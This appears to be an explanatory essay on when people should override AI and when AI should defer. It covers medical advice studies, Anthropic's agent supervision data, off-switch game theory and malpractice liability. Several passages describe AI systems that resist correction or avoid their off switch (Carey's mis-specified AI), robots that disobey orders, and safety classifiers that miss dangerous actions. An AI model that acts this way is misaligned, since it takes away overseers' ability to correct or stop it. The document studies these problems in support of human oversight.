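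The comparison group received suggestions without the deliberate errors, so the gap between the groups combines two effects. Wrong advice may have misled some physicians who would have been right alone, and others may have missed the benefit of good advice. Separating these effects would have required a third group without AI.

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts tended to trust an AI's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to recognise the mistakes. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* similarly reports that physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, and that medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The two accounts may describe the same research, so they are not necessarily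 independent evidence.

Experience probably helps most when a doctor can check the advice against something they already know. For example, a doctor may notice that a proposed diagnosis doesn't fit a symptom, even if the AI explains it fluently. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments instead had to discover from the patients' outcomes that the AI's classification was wrong. Training in how AI works doesn't give a doctor either kind of evidence about a case.

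### How people supervise agents

Someone supervising an AI agent has to decide when to step in, as well as whether its answer is right. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this using records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they see a problem.

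People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the time from when the agent starts work until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every action has less need to interrupt, because they can reject a bad step before it happens. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something seems wrong. But experience may not have caused the change. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, and less satisfied users may have stopped using it.

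The figures do not show whether the interruptions were correct. Suppose 10 of an agent's next 100 turns will go wrong without help. One supervisor interrupts 8 of those 10 turns and 1 of the other 90, while a second interrupts 1 of the 10 and 8 of the 90. Both interrupt 9% of turns, but the first prevents most of the failures and the second almost none. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how the interrupted turns would have ended without the interruption and how many uninterrupted turns failed.

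Many interruptions were not overrides. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to continue alone. Claude itself assigned these categories, and the researchers could not inspect the conversations because of privacy rules.

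A change in the interruption rate is also hard to interpret because the rate depends on the agent as well as the user. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have been paying less attention, but the agent was also making fewer mistakes for them to correct.

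Checking every step becomes less practical as the work gets longer. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. In a separate sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

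The agent can also stop and ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

The model asks more questions on complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it has some awareness of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that the model may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. The increase shows only that the model responds to the difficulty of the task as a whole. Its questions would be a reliable guide for the user only if it also asked more often just before the steps it was about to get wrong.

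## How the cost of mistakes moves the point of override

An AI agent has more reason to stop and ask before deleting a database than before renaming a file, even if it is equally sure about both. The more accurate of the person and the AI should decide if only accuracy matters, but when some mistakes do much more harm than others, it can be better to let the less accurate one decide.

### A worked example

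Suppose an AI is considering an action that is worth 10 to its user if it is good and −10 if it is bad. Doing nothing is worth 0. The AI's calibrated probability that the action is good is p. It can act alone, drop the action, or ask a person, who judges correctly 80% of the time whether the action is good or bad. If the AI asks, the action goes ahead only with the person's approval:

value of acting alone = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

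value of asking = 0.8 × 10p − 0.2 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 2

The AI does better by acting alone only when p is above 0.80, the person's accuracy. That is the crossing point for someone who is equally accurate at every level of AI confidence. When p is below 0.20, asking is worse than doing nothing, so the AI should drop the action.

Now let a bad action cost 50. Acting alone is worth 60p − 50 and asking is worth 18p − 10, so the AI should act alone only when p is above about 0.95. At p = 0.90 it should ask someone less accurate than itself. Over 100 such actions, the results are:

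| | Good actions that go ahead | Bad actions that go ahead | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts alone | 90 | 10 | 900 − 500 = 400 |
| AI asks the person | 72 | 2 | 720 − 100 = 620 |

The person's 26 vetoes add 220 overall, because each of the 8 right ones saves 50 and each of the 18 wrong ones loses 10. On accuracy alone, the person should defer to the AI, since most of the blocked actions were good.

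For a person with accuracy h, the AI should act alone instead of asking if

p / (1 − p) > [h / (1 − h)] × [cost of a bad action / value of a good action]

When failing to act is the more serious mistake, as with an emergency brake, the AI should ask less often. If a good action gains 50 and a bad one loses 10, the threshold for acting without asking falls to 0.44, so an AI that is only 50% sure should brake without consulting a person who is 80% accurate.

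Asking also takes up the person's time. If each question costs t, asking is worth t less, which lowers the threshold for acting alone and raises the one for dropping the action:

| Cost of a bad action | Cost of asking | Drop the action if p is below | Act alone if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
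| 50 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The cost of the person's time lowers the upper threshold much less when a bad action is costly. A time cost of 1 lowers it by 10 points in the first case and by about 2 points in the second.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) reaches the same threshold as Chow's rule, 1 − (cost of the person's work / cost of an error), which is 0.98 if these costs are 1 and 50. This assumes that the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies a junior AI agent that can hand its task to a senior one, replaces the 1 with the senior's reliability. If that reliability is 0.80, the threshold falls to 0.78. An institution that used the first rule with reviewers who are 80% accurate would send them many cases that the AI would have judged better.

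Under the second rule, all errors are equally harmful. Increasing that harm makes the burden of asking matter less, but never pushes the threshold above the senior's reliability. The threshold rose to 0.95 in the worked example because approving a bad action was more harmful than blocking a good one.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, put the same choice in a more general form. An AI wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much a proposed action is worth to them. Call that value U. The AI has three moves:

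- It can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then allows it, which is worth U, or switches the AI off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action of value U. The AI's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its better alternative:

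Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over everything the AI thinks U might be. In the worked example with a costly bad action and p = 0.90, Δ is 6.2 − 4 = 2.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first consider a rational person, who allows the action exactly when U is positive. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be good or bad. If the person in the worked example never made a mistake, asking would be worth 9 and Δ would be 5. Even an AI that was 99.9% sure the action was good would gain slightly by asking, because the person would stop the action only when stopping it was right. The argument depends on the person's decision being related to U, so it gives an AI no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, which would switch it off at random.

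People also make mistakes. If the AI's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

π′(U) measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises. A correction is a decision by the person that goes against the AI's best guess. The second term is what corrections would cost if they were random, and the first is what the AI gains because they are not. Waiting is worthwhile when the AI's uncertainty is large enough to outweigh the person's unreliability.

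To see the sizes involved, suppose the AI's best guess is that an action is worth 10, and compare a person who never errs with one whose own estimate of the value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10:

| AI's uncertainty (σ) | Δ with a person who never errs | Δ with an error-prone person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | −1.3 |
| 10 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

With the error-prone person, the AI should wait only in the last row. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn designers that making an AI more unsure than it should be would make it less useful.

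Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed any pattern of human error instead of assuming a bell curve. Their version separates how often a person allows good actions from how often they stop bad ones, which matters when costs are unequal. For example, one reviewer might allow 95% of good actions but stop only 20% of bad ones, while another allows 70% of good actions and stops 95% of bad ones. With p = 0.90 and a bad action costing 50, the first is right 87.5% of the time and the second 72.5%, but asking the first is worth about 4.6 and asking the second about 6.1. An institution choosing reviewers for dangerous actions should therefore measure how many bad actions they stop, as well as their overall accuracy.

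### Later versions of the game

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the person wants. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with an accurate model of the person does better than one that always obeys, but it must sometimes disobey to do so.

The result depends on the robot's model of what the person wants. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less often than it should. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot errs towards obedience but still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues also point out that a robot that looks for the preferences that best explain its orders should nearly always obey the first one. If it calculates that it should refuse, that suggests its model is missing something. They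 conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

In the original game, the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption and found that an AI should sometimes act without asking even a perfectly rational person. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has is legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely:

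| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average value of 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The AI's best policy is therefore to run code without asking when the worst result is a harmless failure, and to ask when the code might crash the computer.

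The user could do better still, averaging 2, if the AI said which kind of code it had. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. Partial improvements have less predictable effects, and in some games the AI should defer less often when the person has more information.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models an AI that learns what a person wants from examples of their choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. If the person makes mistakes, the AI defers only if it is uncertain about their preferences. If there is a penalty for communicating, an AI that is certain of the person's preferences never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, because it expects to reach the same decision without asking. In 1,000 simulations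 comparing four ways of learning from 30 imperfect choices, the AI that kept only a single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred.

### When the AI is wrong about its own reliability

These results give the AI a reason to defer only if its beliefs are roughly right. Suppose an AI reports 96% confidence in actions that are good 90% of the time. If a bad action loses 50, the AI will act alone and average 4 per action, when asking would average 6.2. Coding agents have overestimated their chances of success by far more than six percentage points. The AI could also be wrong about the person. If it thought an 80% accurate person was right only 60% of the time, its threshold for acting alone would fall from 95% to 88%, so it would no longer ask at 90% confidence.

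Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much damage a mistaken goal can do. In each game, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one game in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, and the AI calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The faulty AI is still unsure what the person wants, but it calculates a higher value for the risky action either way, so no instruction from the person changes its choice. Losses of 50 occur in 5% of all games, enough to make the average result negative whatever the person does.

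Adding an off switch does not help if the AI decides whether to obey it. If the designers instead force the AI to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. But the losses return if the AI can avoid situations in which the switch works. Rewarding the AI for shutting down does not help either, because in Carey's example the working version then shuts down too.

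Carey concludes that the switch should depend on a small, simple piece of software that engineers can verify and that the AI has no incentive to remove or avoid, even when much of the rest of the AI's design is wrong. This is a convincing reply to the objection. An institution can use an AI's confidence to choose which questions the AI brings to a person, but not to decide whether the person may stop the AI, because the error that makes an override necessary could also prevent it.

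Building such a system is difficult. *Human Control* (2023) reported that no algorithm yet gave an AI an incentive to accept corrections across plausible toy examples. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the AI five goals in strict order of priority, with deference to people first and the task last, so that no reward for the task can outweigh deference. The paper proves that the probability of breaking a safety rule stays within a limit even if the AI learns each goal imperfectly.

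An unconditional override still does harm when people misuse it, as the toddler might. Designers can reduce that harm by choosing carefully who can use the override.

### Checking only the actions that could do serious harm

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent check with a person when its confidence is low, when it would exceed its budget, or when the action is irreversible. The last condition applies no matter how confident the agent is, so it gives some protection against overconfidence.

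Claude Code applies a similar distinction but uses software for most of the checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when users had to approve each action, they stopped paying attention and accepted 93% of the requests. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because users can review and undo the edits. A separate AI classifier checks riskier actions and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to asking for approval.

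Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

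These results contradict the original off-switch game, in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people rarely make mistakes when much is at stake. In their model, someone who is right 80% of the time when 10 is at stake would be right 99.9% of the time when 50 is at stake. But people who have approved dozens of harmless requests may not notice that the next one is different.

A reviewer's inattention removes most of the benefit of asking. Suppose a reviewer approves 97% of good actions and stops 13.6% of bad ones. In the worked example where p = 0.90 and a bad action loses 50, asking the reviewer is worth about 4.4, compared with 4 for acting alone. Even a small deduction for the reviewer's time would cancel the gain.

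The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be with something to lose. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so differences between users or their tasks could explain part of that gap.

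The classifier's own design trades false alarms against missed dangers. In an earlier version, a fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones that agents had attempted in real work. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, though the miss rates came from only 52 actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would be worthwhile as long as a missed danger did less than about 780 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible for ordinary programming but not for work on a company's most important systems. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

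Asking less often may also make people more attentive when the AI does ask. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that users do not approve everything automatically.

### Doctors who disagree with an AI

The person who decides whether to override an AI may face different consequences from the person affected by the decision. A missed diagnosis harms the patient, but the doctor may also be sued for it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had disagreed with an AI.

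The study, published in *NEJM AI*, gave more than 1,300 people one of several versions of two invented lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one lawsuit, a radiologist had missed a bleed in a patient's brain:

| What jurors learned about the AI | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
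| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often scans it cleared were abnormal | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the second lawsuit, over a missed lung cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Jurors have some reason to treat a correct AI warning as evidence that a careful radiologist could have seen the problem. But a warning is much weaker evidence if the AI also flags many healthy scans, and jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rates. Lawsuits also give a one-sided picture of overrides, because a patient has no reason to sue a doctor who correctly ignored a false alarm.

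The pattern extends to treatment, where the public judged a doctor's choice less reasonable when an AI had disagreed with it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people in the United States and Germany to rate a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose on a seven-point scale of reasonableness. The patient came to harm in every version of the case. The American public rated the standard dose 5.45 on average when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had recommended something else. The German public showed a similar gap, but among 248 German physicians the difference was too small to rule out chance.

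These legal risks can move a doctor's threshold away from what is best for the patient. Suppose an unnecessary scan does the patient 1 unit of harm and a missed bleed does 20. The doctor should order a scan when the chance of a bleed is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If missing a bleed after an AI warning also exposes the doctor to legal risk equal to another 20 units, the doctor's own threshold falls to 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. When the AI flags a scan and the real chance of a bleed is 3%, overriding the AI is better for the patient but worse for the doctor. Michael Bernstein, who led the juror study, warns that doctors may order unnecessary scans and examinations for this reason.

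The evidence comes from people who read short invented cases, without the expert witnesses and deliberation of a real jury trial. The direction of the effect is still a concern, because it discourages doctors from overriding the AI regardless of which is more likely to be right.

Careful review reduces the radiologist's legal risk. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a follow-up study in which the AI had again flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed. In that study, 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. A second reading takes time, which reduces the savings hospitals hope to get from AI.

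Changes in the law could also affect when doctors override AI. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. The association wants responsibility to fall on developers, or on hospitals that require their staff to use the product. Such a law would help doctors who had followed bad advice, but unless it also protected those who had good reasons to reject the advice, it could make following the AI even safer for doctors than overriding it.
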